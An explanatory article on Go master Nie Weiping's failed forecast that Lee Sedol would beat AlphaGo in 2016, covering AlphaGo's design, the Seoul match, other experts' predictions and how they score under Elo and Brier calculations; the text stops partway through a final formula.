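# Nie Weiping's forecast of a human win over AlphaGo and his later praise of the program

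## Nie Weiping, AlphaGo and the match of March 2016

Nie Weiping (1952–2026) was a Chinese professional Go player and for decades one of the most famous in his country. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program from the London company DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. Nie predicted a human win, but AlphaGo won four games to one. Within a year Nie was urging other players to learn from it.

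His opinion carried weight because of his record against Japan, whose players had long dominated the game. A Japanese delegation that visited China in 1960 won 32 of 35 games, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The Chinese association raised Nie to nine dan, the top professional rank, in 1982. Two years later the China–Japan Supermatches began, a team contest in which the winner of each game stays on to meet the next opponent. Nie was the last Chinese player left in the first edition and beat the three remaining Japanese players. In the second he was again the last, and he beat the remaining five. His winning run reached 11 games over the first four editions, according to a Xinhua count cited by Capital FM (2026). In March 1988 the state sports commission gave him the title "Go Sage", which Xinmin Weekly (2026) described as the only honour in Chinese Go to come from official recognition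 instead of a tournament. He also coached the national team from 1986, and his pupils Chang Hao and Gu Li both became world champions. By 2016 he was 63 and no longer a contender, but people still asked him to assess positions and players. His 1995 English-language book is subtitled *The Art of Positional Judgment*. He died in Beijing on 14 January 2026.

### Why Go was hard for computers

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores points for the area they control, White receives extra points to compensate for moving second (7.5 in the Seoul match), and the higher score wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones, and their number roughly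 measures the gap between the two players. In 2012 and 2013 the best programs still needed four or five to beat nine-dan professionals.

A computer could in principle try every line of play to its end and pick a winning one. The first four moves alone can be played in nearly 17 billion ways, and the first ten in about 3 × 10^25. The games in Seoul lasted between 176 and 280 moves.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, says Go is hard for computers because its search space is enormous and its positions are difficult to evaluate. Chess programs cannot search to the end of the game either, so they stop after some number of moves and add up the value of the pieces, which gives a simple and fairly accurate estimate of who is ahead. This method does not work in Go because all stones are alike,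 and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and on what it can influence much later in the game.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Tian Yuandong, a researcher at Facebook, had written a rival program called DarkForest. His *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) explains that AlphaGo combined two large neural networks and a much cruder move-picker in one search.

The policy network proposes moves by scoring every point on the board for a given position. DeepMind trained it on some 30 million moves from games strong amateurs played on an internet server, until it could predict the human player's choice 57 percent of the time. Such a network can play without any search, and Tian thought it fair to call the result a model of a player's feel for the game. When his own network played this way, it had excellent whole-board sense but made elementary blunders in close fighting, much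 as a strong player does when moving without thinking.

The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. Consecutive positions in a game look almost the same and share one result, so a network trained on many of them tends to memorise games instead of learning to judge positions.

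AlphaGo also judged positions by rollout. The crude move-picker, about a thousand times faster than the policy network but much less accurate, played the position out to the end, and the program recorded who won.

Monte Carlo tree search ties the parts together. Starting from the current position, the program follows a line of play, at first preferring moves to which the policy network gives high scores. When it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored, it computes

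V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the rollout, and λ is the weight on the rollout, which DeepMind set at 0.5. It then feeds V back into the running average of every move on the path and begins again. As the number of visits grows, these averages count for more and the policy network's first preferences for less.

Two features of this design are relevant to how professionals later judged AlphaGo's play. The program maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it chooses a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. The search may also barely explore a move if the policy network gives it a low score.

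How much each part contributed can be put in Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength whose differences translate into results. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In DeepMind's internal tournament, the complete program, running on a single machine, had an Elo rating of 2,890, and a version without the value network had 2,416. With that 474-point gap, the complete program should win about 94 games in 100 against the other version (1 / (1 + 10^(−474/400)) ≈ 0.94). Removing the policy network lowered the rating more, by about 800 points.

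### The Fan Hui match

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against a professional in London between 5 and 9 October 2015. The opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, a 2-dan professional ranked in the 600s worldwide. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by two and a half points and the others by resignation. Fan won two of the five informal games, which were played at a faster pace. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016, when it released the news together with the paper. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. According to Tian, people commonly expected that machines would take ten to thirty years to catch up with professionals.

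In the six weeks between the announcement and the match in Seoul, the Fan Hui games were the main evidence Nie and every other professional had about AlphaGo's strength. Reviewers found that it played steadily but had weaknesses, especially a poor grasp of the whole board. In the second game, for instance, it passed up the capture of some white stones in the lower left corner.

These were reasonable readings, but the games were poor evidence of how AlphaGo would do against Lee. A program that ignores its margin will let a capture go if it is winning anyway, so a move that looks slack may be a mistake or a safe way to win. In the corner just mentioned, it could well have been a safe way to win. Fan was also not strong enough to force the program to play its best. The larger problem was that DeepMind went on improving AlphaGo for five months after the London match, and nobody outside the company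 could tell by how much. Ratings that DeepMind published in 2017 put the October version, AlphaGo Fan, at 3,144 and the March version, AlphaGo Lee, at 3,739. By the Elo formula, the newer version would score about 97 percent against the older. DeepMind also said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three handicap stones. A professional could therefore have judged the October games perfectly and still have been badly wrong about the version that Lee would face.

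### Five games in Seoul

Lee had just turned 33 and had won 18 international titles, more than anyone except his compatriot Lee Chang-ho. He expected to win comfortably. Each side had two hours, followed by three 60-second periods of byo-yomi, overtime in which each move has a time limit. All five games ended in resignation.

| Game | Date (2016) | Black | Moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | Lee Sedol | 186 | AlphaGo |
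| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | 211 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 March | Lee Sedol | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 March | AlphaGo | 180 | Lee Sedol |
| 5 | 15 March | Lee Sedol | 280 | AlphaGo |

Lee played an unusual seventh move in the first game, apparently to take the program out of familiar patterns, and AlphaGo answered it efficiently. Lee recovered, but at move 102 AlphaGo invaded his right side, and he thought for more than ten minutes before replying. Afterwards he blamed his opening for his loss. Cho Hanseung, a Korean professional, said the program had improved greatly since October.

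The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in game two, a shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals routinely play shoulder hits against stones on the third line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which is normally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional commentating in English, called the move "creative" and "unique". Lee took unusually long to answer it. Another professional, An Younggil, admired both the move and Lee's reply, and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee himself had not felt ahead at any point. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that the program's estimate had clearly favoured it from about the middle of the game, when the professional commentators could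 not tell who was leading.

In the third game Lee attacked early, which was his great strength, but gained little. AlphaGo had control by move 48. Late in the game Lee started a complicated ko, a position in which the players could recapture single stones from each other forever if the rules did not make them play elsewhere first. Some observers had wondered whether the program could handle a ko, but it did, and Lee lost the match. An and his co-author David Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was stronger than any known human player, but Lee said that evening that the program still had weaknesses, the Zhengzhou Evening News (2016) reported.

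In game four the next day, Lee took territory around the edges, let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence in the top and centre, and then invaded it. Commentators had begun to give up on his position when, at move 78, he wedged a white stone into a gap between black stones in the middle of the board. Gu Li, Nie's former pupil, called it a "divine move" and said he had not seen it coming. AlphaGo replied badly, but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate did not collapse until move 87, and a string of very poor moves followed. The program resigned at move 180 because it was set to do so once its estimate fell below 20 percent.

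Tian based his explanation on the design of the search. DarkForest's policy network ranked Lee's move 31st when he gave it the position. If AlphaGo's network scored the move similarly low, the search would have spent little time on it and had no good answer ready. He also suspected the value network, because AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for some ten moves after the wedge. Half the weight in that estimate was fixed on the value network, so he thought the rollouts could not correct it. Tian was inferring this from outside DeepMind, but it fits what DeepMind's Aja Huang said in June 2016, that the networks had not rated move 78 as likely and had not guided the program to the right continuation. Tian and Huang also agreed that a correct reply would have kept AlphaGo ahead. The move was brilliant in the sense that it was very hard to find and to answer, and AlphaGo's failure to answer it decided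 the game.

Lee had won with White and thought a win with Black would be worth more, so he asked to play Black in the last game and was allowed to. Early on, AlphaGo misplayed the lower right corner, where it may have missed the tombstone squeeze, a sequence that professionals recognise at sight but that otherwise takes a long calculation to find. Lee led for a while, then played too cautiously in the upper left. AlphaGo drew level by about move 90 and went on to hold a small lead to the end of the game, the longest of the match. The Korean association awarded the program an honorary nine dan.

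The 4–1 score is hard to reconcile with the ratings AlphaGo's developers gave after the match, about 4,500 for AlphaGo and roughly 3,500 for Lee (Tian's text has 350, plainly a misprint). A gap of 1,000 points implies an expected score of 99.7 percent, which would have given Lee a less than 2 percent chance of winning at least one of the five games. Tian's explanation was that AlphaGo's rating came entirely from games between its own versions, which could all share a flaw that none of them exposed. In 2017 DeepMind published a lower rating of 3,739, which implies an expected score of about 80 percent against Lee, or four wins in five. But this rating was settled after the match, so its agreement with the result doesn't test its accuracy.

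Lee said after the last game that he had never thought of AlphaGo as his superior and that humans could still compete with it. The Zhengzhou Evening News argued similarly in its commentary that a machine would have beaten humanity at Go only when it had won every game against many professionals. AlphaGo did so less than ten months later, winning 60 straight games online.

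## What Nie said before, during and after the match

In less than a year, Nie went from expecting an easy win for Lee Sedol to writing that a computer had overturned the traditions of Go. The evidence for this change is uneven. Soon after the match, Gu Xianfeng (2016) reported the forecast in one sentence of *奇点降临* ("The Singularity Arrives"), an essay for a Chinese science magazine. Xinmin Weekly quoted Nie's verdict on the result ten years after the match, when he had died. Nie published two columns on the Chinese news platform Toutiao in January 2017. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), a report from AlphaGo's last match in the magazine The World of Chinese, includes a remark he made there as a commentator.

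| Date | What Nie said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 March 2016 | Lee would beat AlphaGo easily | Retelling by Gu Xianfeng, without Nie's words |
| After the match, day unknown | All the human masters tied together could no longer beat the computer | Quotation in Xinmin Weekly, 2026 |
| 3 January 2017 | Master had overturned Go tradition | Headline of his own column |
| 19 January 2017 | Lee Chang-ho was studying AlphaGo's style | Headline of his own column |
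| 27 May 2017 | AlphaGo had won by move 38 | Quotation in The World of Chinese |
| 2024 | AI had overturned much Go theory, but people were still the greatest | Quotation in Xinmin Weekly, taken from other media |

### The forecast

Gu Xianfeng, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, wrote that Nie and Ke Jie had both said publicly before the match that Lee would beat AlphaGo easily. Ke was 18 and the top-ranked player in the world. Gu did not give Nie's words, the date, a score or any reasons. The 5–0 score in his next sentence was Lee's own target. Gu's essay is about machines outgrowing human control, and he uses Nie's opinion to set up the surprise of the result, so he had no need to be exact about it.

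As reported, the forecast concerned Lee and this one match. It did not concern what computers might do some day. It was also a forecast of a comfortable win, which is a bolder thing to predict than a win. Suppose Lee had the same chance p in each of the five games, and that no game affected the next. His chance of winning at least four would be

p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p)

which reaches one half when p is about 0.69. Anyone who thought a 4–1 or 5–0 win more likely than not therefore had to give Lee at least a 69 percent chance in every game. At that figure, the chance that Lee would win only one game or none was under 4 percent. Nie named no percentage, and he may have used a milder word than "easily". But if Gu Xianfeng reported him fairly, he was wrong about the margin as well as the winner.

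Nie was not one of China's strongest active players before the match. Xia and Xia (2016), in *囲碁の「酷」と人智の「魔」*, a Japanese study of Go and AI, put him 120th among 401 active Chinese players in late 2015. They also described opinion before the match as wholly on Lee's side, so Nie, the most famous judge of positions in China, shared the common view.

Nie had some contact with computer Go before the match. On 7 March 2016, two days before the first game, his Go school and the company NovuMind launched a rival to AlphaGo. Liu (2016) reported this in *吴韧：计算机围棋是人工智能技术的充分体现*, an interview with NovuMind's founder, Wu Ren. Wu said a test version running on a laptop had already beaten a professional 4-dan, and he planned to have the program play world-class opponents within the year. Liu quoted nothing from Nie, and the school may have done little more than lend its name. Still, it would have been odd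 for Nie to help launch such a program if he believed that no computer could ever reach the top, which is another reason not to apply his forecast beyond March 2016.

### The verdict on the match

Xinmin Weekly reported that Nie commentated on the games in Seoul and said afterwards that all the human masters tied together could no longer beat the computer. The magazine did not give the date of the remark or the outlet that first carried it. Nie could have made it the same evening or some months later, and the wording may have changed in ten years of retelling.

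If he said it in March 2016, he conceded the program's superiority sooner than Lee, who still thought humans could compete, and much sooner than Ke. On the day after the match, Science and Technology Daily (2016) reported that most leading Chinese and Korean players now accepted the program's strength, and named Ke as the exception. Nie and Ke had made the same forecast, but only Nie changed his mind after the five games.

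Taken literally, the remark was stronger than the result justified. Lee had just beaten AlphaGo on his own, and a group of strong players discussing each move might have avoided some of his mistakes. On 26 May 2017, five of China's best professionals played AlphaGo as a team and lost, which was close to a literal test. But the program was by then much stronger than the one in Seoul, so the team's defeat can't settle whether Nie was right about the earlier version, though he had certainly seen that programs were overtaking human players.

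### The two columns of January 2017

Nie's column of 3 January 2017 was headlined, in rough translation, "Mysterious expert Master has overturned Go tradition, further proving Fujisawa Hideyuki's saying". Master was the account name of an unidentified player who had been beating professionals online since 29 December. By the end of 2 January it had won 41 games in a row. On 4 January American Go E-Journal's *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (2017) reported that nearly everyone thought Master was a computer program but that people were still arguing about whether it was AlphaGo. DeepMind confirmed later that day that it was. By then Master had beaten Nie too.

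The column is better evidence than praise from a week later would have been, because Nie was not repeating DeepMind's announcement or excusing his own defeat. He may have guessed what Master was, or been told, since Ke had known privately. He also knew the results, and 41 straight wins would have impressed him whatever the moves looked like. So the column was not a blind test of his judgement, but he did commit himself before he had to.

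Saying that Master had overturned tradition was a larger concession than saying that computers were stronger. A professional could accept that a program wins by calculating more accurately and still believe that humans already had the right theory of the game. Much of that theory consists of joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that players regard as fair to both sides. Joseki depend on judgements about thickness, meaning solid stones with few weaknesses, which are valuable because they influence later fighting.

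On 31 December, in its 23rd game, Master made an early invasion at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges of a corner. The invader gets a small, safe territory, while the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Players had long thought this a bad trade for the invader early in the game, when the wall has plenty of empty board to influence. Xu Ying, a Chinese professional, recalled that teachers never let children play there so early, The World of Chinese reported. If the move is good, players had overvalued the wall and had to reconsider every joseki that relied on the same valuation. Nie had built his reputation, and written a book, on positional judgement of this kind.

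Fujisawa Hideyuki, a Japanese nine-dan who died in 2009, had been one of Nie's teachers and one of the opponents he beat in the Supermatches. The saying in the headline is probably the one Chinese players quote most often from him: if there are a hundred things to know about Go, he knew seven. If so, Master's refutation of the textbooks supported Fujisawa's view, because a program can be expected to find good moves that the best players never considered if they understand only a small part of the game. Ke gave a similar estimate in May 2017, when he said that he used to think he knew 50 percent of the truth of Go and now thought he knew two percent.

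The headline of Nie's 19 January column was that Lee Chang-ho was studying the "AlphaGo style" and that Japanese players could still put up a fight if they dropped their burdens. Nie presumably meant a fight against Chinese and Korean players. Lee Chang-ho was 41 and had won more international titles than anyone else, so he was a pointed example for younger players who thought they had nothing to relearn. The Chinese word for "style" here, *liu*, is the one Go players use for a human school of play, as in the "Chinese style" opening. Two weeks after Master's last game, Nie seems to have been less concerned with whether anyone could beat AlphaGo than with how players could use its ideas against each other.

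Both columns appeared under Nie's name, so they are stronger evidence than the retold forecast. An editor may have chosen a stronger word than Nie's by putting "overturned" in a headline to attract readers, but Nie was still using the word in 2024, which suggests that it did not exaggerate his view.

### Move 38 in Wuzhen

In May 2017 Ke, who had entered Nie's Go school at seven, played three games against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, in eastern China. He had lost the first two when Nie arrived to commentate, an hour into the third. AlphaGo was playing Black, and the game had reached move 38. The World of Chinese reported that Nie announced "Black has already won" while the audience was still applauding him. People in the hall were amused and rather relieved, and several journalists began writing up the result. Ke continued playing and lost the game.

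Nie was right this time, but he needed little positional judgement to be right. AlphaGo had won all 60 of its online games and both of its earlier games against Ke, so anyone who predicted its win before the first move would also have been right. The remark is more useful for showing how far his expectations had moved. In March 2016 he had expected a human to win easily, and 14 months later he gave a stronger human no chance with most of the game still to play. He seems to have been about equally sure both times.

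### Learning from AI without copying it

Nie's school later installed an AI training system. Xinmin Weekly reported that he told students to use it to break out of fixed habits of thought, but to keep their own creativity and not depend on it so much that their openings all became alike. These aims conflict, because if every student replaces old habits with the program's moves, those moves become the new habits.

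The advice makes most sense if Nie was distinguishing between learning a move and understanding it. Hu Yuqing, a leading amateur player, told the magazine that a Go program gives a winning percentage, an estimated margin and a recommended move, all of which are hard to interpret without considerable skill. Players who only memorise the recommendations know what to play but not why, and improve little. They are also likely to be lost when an opponent leaves the memorised sequence, which is when they need the creativity Nie wanted to protect.

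In 2024 a reporter asked Nie about AI during a live Go broadcast. He answered that people had to accept that AI had overturned earlier Go theory, but that humans had made it and would ultimately control it. However well it played, he said, "the greatest is still people". Xinmin Weekly took the exchange from other media, so its account is also secondhand.

In this answer Nie did not take back anything he had said about strength, because he was now measuring greatness by the ability to create a Go program rather than the ability to play Go. By that measure the credit belongs to AlphaGo's engineers, and it is not obvious why a professional Go player should share in it, other than by being human. His other reason, that humans will keep control of AI, was a new forecast that no Go game could support.

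Nie completely reversed his opinion of who plays better. He also came to think that much of what professionals had taught was wrong, but these sources contain no earlier statement of his on that point for comparison. He may always have had faith in human creativity. That would have been a natural reason to back Lee in 2016, but Gu Xianfeng reported no reasons, and Nie's remarks about creativity come from much later.

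Nie did not mention in any of these remarks that he had predicted a human win. His remark about the tied-up masters comes closest, since it abandons the belief behind the forecast. But he said that humans could *no longer* beat the computer, and he could have said that while still thinking he had been right to back them before.

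## What other Go professionals and observers predicted

Most leading professionals shared Nie's view that Lee Sedol would win comfortably. A few people in the Go world and in computer science thought the match was closer to even, and AlphaGo was the favourite on one forecasting website.

A forecast is better evidence if it was on record before the first game. Someone who first mentions a prediction after 9 March may have adjusted it to the result or remembered it selectively. Nie's forecast is one of the later ones because Gu Xianfeng retold it after the match, although Gu had no obvious reason to make it look better than it was.

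### Forecasts on record before the first game

On 27 January, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Nature published several people's views on the coming match with Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* (2016) reprinted them. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had solved draughts, said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy that learned fast but lacked experience, and thought it might need another year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. She had at first assumed that the challengers did not know how strong Lee Sedol was, but changed her mind when she heard more about the program. David Silver of DeepMind, who gave no probability, said his team would be "very disappointed" to lose but that humans had tricks it could not train against.

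Lee himself was much more confident, predicting on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, as Youkyung Lee reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016). Judging by the October games, he thought the program was slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to improve. He was blunter in a Korean interview from about 5 March, which a member of the Go forum Life in 19x19 translated in the thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016). He said that AlphaGo was not of professional standard, that going by its games with Fan he could give it two handicap stones and still win, and that a 4–1 win would be an upset.

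The same forum member summarised another Korean article, in which Park Junghwan, Ke Jie and Iyama Yuta, the leading players of South Korea, China and Japan, all expected Lee to win 5–0. The summary is secondhand and doesn't quote the players, but it supports Gu Xianfeng's account of what Ke had said.

Lee became more cautious on 8 March, after Demis Hassabis explained to him how the program worked. He now thought it might have acquired some human intuition and that the score would probably not be 5–0, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* (2016). He also said he could lose through human error, which Youkyung Lee's *Go master* (2016) described as his first admission of weakness against the program. But he still expected to win the match and told reporters that he had never thought about losing the first game, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident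 about beating AlphaGo* (2016).

The French research organisation CNRS interviewed two researchers, Cauwet and Teytaud, for the week of the match, and neither picked a winner. In *Human vs Machine* (2016), they thought Lee would have comfortably beaten the October version of AlphaGo, and said DeepMind's engineers accepted this. But the engineers also said the current version was much stronger. The two researchers thought DeepMind's optimism might prove reliable, because only DeepMind could test that claim.

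The clearest numbers come from Good Judgment Open, a website that scores people's probability forecasts for accuracy. In early February, two of its "superforecasters", people with outstanding records, gave AlphaGo chances of 5 percent and 8 percent. The first thought Lee was a far stronger player than Fan. Another user told the second that others were at 60 percent or more, and asked whether he would bet on Lee at odds that were very attractive given his forecast. He agreed that it would be a good bet but said he would not take it, and added that part of his 8 percent was "playing the game" of the site. On 8 March, the crowd gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance. The question page, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), gives a final figure of 98 percent, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo was already two games ahead.

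Amateurs on Life in 19x19 mostly sided with the professionals. Of 113 votes in the forum's poll, 80 were for Lee, 23 for AlphaGo and 10 for "too close to call". Some of the AlphaGo votes may have been cast late. The page now shows 12 votes for a 4–1 AlphaGo win, but when the match ended, Uberdude, the British amateur who started the poll, congratulated only seven people on predicting that score.

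| Forecaster | Role | Date (2016) | Forecast | Stated reason | Revision by mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer | Computer scientist, University of Alberta | 27 January | Lee wins | AlphaGo lacked experience | None known |
| Hajin Lee | Secretary general, International Go Federation | 27 January | 50% each | Both sides were very strong | None known |
| David Silver | DeepMind | 27 January | Hoped to win, no number | Humans had tricks the team could not train against | None known |
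| Two superforecasters | Good Judgment Open | Early February | 5% and 8% for AlphaGo | Lee far stronger than Fan (one of the two) | None known |
| Lee Sedol | AlphaGo's opponent | 22 February | 5–0 or 4–1 for Lee | Program slightly weaker, too little time to improve | 8 March: 5–0 unlikely, but still expected to win |
| Ke Jie | Top-ranked player in the world | About 5 March | 5–0 for Lee | Not reported | Gave himself 60% against AlphaGo |
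| Park Junghwan, Iyama Yuta | Leading players of South Korea and Japan | About 5 March | 5–0 for Lee | Not reported | None known |
| Marie-Liesse Cauwet, Olivier Teytaud | Researchers | Week of the match | No pick | Only DeepMind knew how far the program had improved | None known |
| Life in 19x19 poll | Mostly amateurs | From late January | 71% of votes for Lee, 20% for AlphaGo | Various | Organiser: AlphaGo had "improved a lot" |

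### Forecasts reported after the first game

Zhu Shiqi's *AlphaGo首战胜李世石* (2016), published on the Chinese news site ifeng less than an hour after Lee lost the first game, reported three more forecasts. Jiang Zhujiu, a nine-dan professional, said he had expected AlphaGo's first win to come in the fifth game, because a computer needs time to learn. He was wrong about how the program worked. Hassabis had said the day before that AlphaGo would not change during the match, since it needed thousands of games to learn anything. Jiang also said he would have counted even a single win in the match as a victory for the computer.

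The other two were computer scientists who spoke of the match as still to come, so Zhu had probably interviewed them before it started. Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University expected AlphaGo to win at most one game. William Wang of Carnegie Mellon University thought the most likely score was 4–1 to Lee, unless the program had improved sharply in recent months or DeepMind had tuned it to Lee's games.

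Cheng Jingde, a computer scientist at Saitama University in Japan, said he had expected Lee to struggle. In *计算机科学角度分析Google AlphaGo战胜李世乭的必然性*, an article for the Chinese journal Science and Technology Review, Cheng (2016) quoted his earlier forecast that Lee would be in serious trouble if AlphaGo could really teach and evaluate itself in a general way and if Lee was ahead of Fan only in experience. Cheng did not say where he had published the forecast, and in the article, written after AlphaGo's first win, he called the win inevitable. His forecast was more careful, and in it he correctly identified the program's capacity to improve as the main issue.

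| Forecaster | Role | When reported (2016) | Forecast | Stated reason | Revision by mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie Weiping | Former top player and national coach | After the match | Lee wins easily | None reported | Said all human masters together could not win (day unknown) |
| Jiang Zhujiu | Professional, 9 dan | 9 March | First AlphaGo win in game five | A computer needs time to learn | Expected the other games to be fierce |
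| Zhou Zhihua | Computer scientist, Nanjing | 9 March | 5–0 or 4–1 for Lee | Published methods not good enough | None known |
| William Wang | Computer scientist, Carnegie Mellon | 9 March | 4–1 for Lee most likely | October games well below top level | None known |
| Cheng Jingde | Computer scientist, Saitama | After game one | Lee more likely to lose | Program could improve itself quickly | Took game one as confirmation |

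### Right about October, wrong about March

By early March, professionals who had studied the Fan Hui games agreed that AlphaGo would have lost to a top player in October, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016). The ratings support this view. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives ratings for the two AlphaGo versions. Lee Sedol's can be estimated from Go Ratings, a website that ranks professionals by their results. After the fourth game, the site listed AlphaGo at 3,533, according to SHINE's *Go champ primed for battle with computer* (2016), and one place above Lee, according to DW. Lee's rating was therefore a little under 3,533, and 3,500 is close enough for a rough calculation.

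| Opponent | Rating | Gap to Lee (3,500) | Lee's expected score per game | Lee's chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 3,144 | Lee 356 ahead | 0.89 | 99% |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | Lee 239 behind | 0.20 | 6% |

The program needed to gain 356 points in five months to match Lee, and it gained 595. It would have been sensible to predict that Lee would beat the October version 5–0 or 4–1.

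Outsiders could have worked out most of the table's first row in January. Members of Life in 19x19 pointed out in the poll thread that Go Ratings gave Fan a 3 percent chance of beating Lee, and that DeepMind's first paper put AlphaGo about 250 points above Fan. A 3 percent chance implies a gap of about 600 points between Fan and Lee, which would put AlphaGo about 350 points behind Lee, almost exactly as in the table.

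These numbers are less precise than they look. Go Ratings had only 11 of Fan's games, the last from December 2014. DeepMind rated its programs at five seconds a move, whereas each side in Seoul had two hours. DeepMind's scale also may not exactly match that of Go Ratings. But even if Lee's true rating on DeepMind's scale had been 100 points higher, he would still have been the underdog in March, with an expected score of about 0.31 per game.

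So the forecasters misjudged how fast AlphaGo would improve, which many of them estimated from how people learn. John Tilley, an amateur who joined the forum to post his prediction, cited Cho Chikun, one of Japan's greatest players, who needed six years to go from pupil to professional 1-dan and about twelve more to start winning major titles. Tilley argued that AlphaGo had done the easy part and would win one game at most. Another member objected that people slow down as they approach the limits of their brains, and that a machine's limits are different. Schaeffer instead compared AlphaGo with another machine, Deep Blue, which took eight years to go from regularly beating chess grandmasters in 1989 to beating the world champion.

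Zhou expected slow progress for a technical reason. When two versions of a program learn from each other's games, he said, they improve only while both are good and differ from each other, and the differences soon disappear. Two children of amateur 1-dan strength might reach 2-dan by playing each other, but even ten million games a day would not take them to 4- or 5-dan. To go further, he argued, the program would need many more games by players as strong as Lee.

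The analogy leaves out the fact that the rules decide who won each game, so the program always gets some correct information about its play, however weak both sides are. It also leaves out search. A program that searches before each move finds better moves than its network would choose alone, and the network can learn from them. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned this way from random play without any human games, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. Zhou could not have known about that experiment, but he had no good evidence that the limit he described lay below Lee Sedol's level.

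There was also some evidence that AlphaGo had improved quickly. Uberdude noted in January that it had apparently been about as strong as an amateur 3-dan in February 2015, eight months before it beat a professional. But he expected smaller gains from then on, and voted for Lee. A member writing as Firebrand explained the uncertainty better. If DeepMind had trained AlphaGo for as long as was useful before playing Fan, there would be little left to gain by March. If DeepMind had hurried to get ahead of Facebook's program, the March version might be on a completely different level. Firebrand declined to guess which was true.

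DeepMind's decision to play the match was also weak evidence that AlphaGo might win. The company had picked the opponent and the date, knew how well its latest version was playing, and was risking its reputation in front of a worldwide audience, though a narrow defeat would still have been good publicity. But those who considered what DeepMind knew, such as Hajin Lee and the two researchers in France, were noticeably less confident of a human win than those who relied on the October games.

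### How opinions changed during the match

Michael Redmond changed his expectations within hours. After the first game, he said that AlphaGo had won once and would probably win again, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues* (2016). Lee told reporters the same day that he had never thought he would lose. Science and Technology Daily reported that by the time Lee was 3–0 down, some players believed AlphaGo could give any human a head start, and that his win in game four restored some hope. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, thought the program could give him a two-stone handicap. Yu Bin, a Chinese nine-dan, said it understood the game better than humans did.

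Some of these revisions went too far. After the second game, 73 forecasters on the site Metaculus collectively gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one of the remaining three, or about 9 percent per game (*Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 2016). DeepMind's later rating implied a 20 percent chance per game, and so a 49 percent chance of at least one win, and Lee won the second of the three.

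Ke Jie changed his mind less than most. Xinmin Weekly reported that after the first game he wrote on Weibo that AlphaGo could not beat him even if it had beaten Lee. SHINE dated a shorter version of the remark to before the match, but the longer wording makes more sense after Lee had lost. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016) reported that during the match Ke said he did not want to play AlphaGo because it was weaker than he was and might copy his style. He also put his chances against it at 60 percent, and after the fifth game he still believed he could win, though he expected this to get harder as the program improved.

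Ke was still much less confident at 60 percent than when he predicted that Lee, whom he considered a weaker player than himself, would win 5–0. He had therefore accepted that AlphaGo was close to his own level, while Nie eventually decided that human players could not match it.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Lee lost, so the outcome of "Lee wins the match" is zero and the score is the square of the probability given to a Lee win.

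| Probability that Lee wins | Who held it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anyone who was certain | 1 |
| 95% | First superforecaster | 0.90 |
| 92% | Second superforecaster | 0.85 |
| 70% | Example of moderate confidence | 0.49 |
| 50% | Hajin Lee | 0.25 |
| 35% | Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 0.12 |

The professionals predicted match scores or used adverbs instead of giving probabilities, so their Brier scores can only be estimated roughly. A player who expected 5–0 or 4–1 gave Lee at least a 69 percent chance of winning each game. That implies at least an 82 percent chance of winning the match and a Brier score of at least 0.67. On this reading, Nie, Ke, Park, Iyama and Lee himself all score between 0.67 and 1, and their statements are too imprecise to rank them within that range. Nie did about as badly as the best active players in the world and clearly worse than Hajin Lee.

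The exact result was harder on confident forecasters than the Brier score suggests. If Lee's chance in each game was p, the probability that he would win exactly one of five was

5p(1 − p)^4

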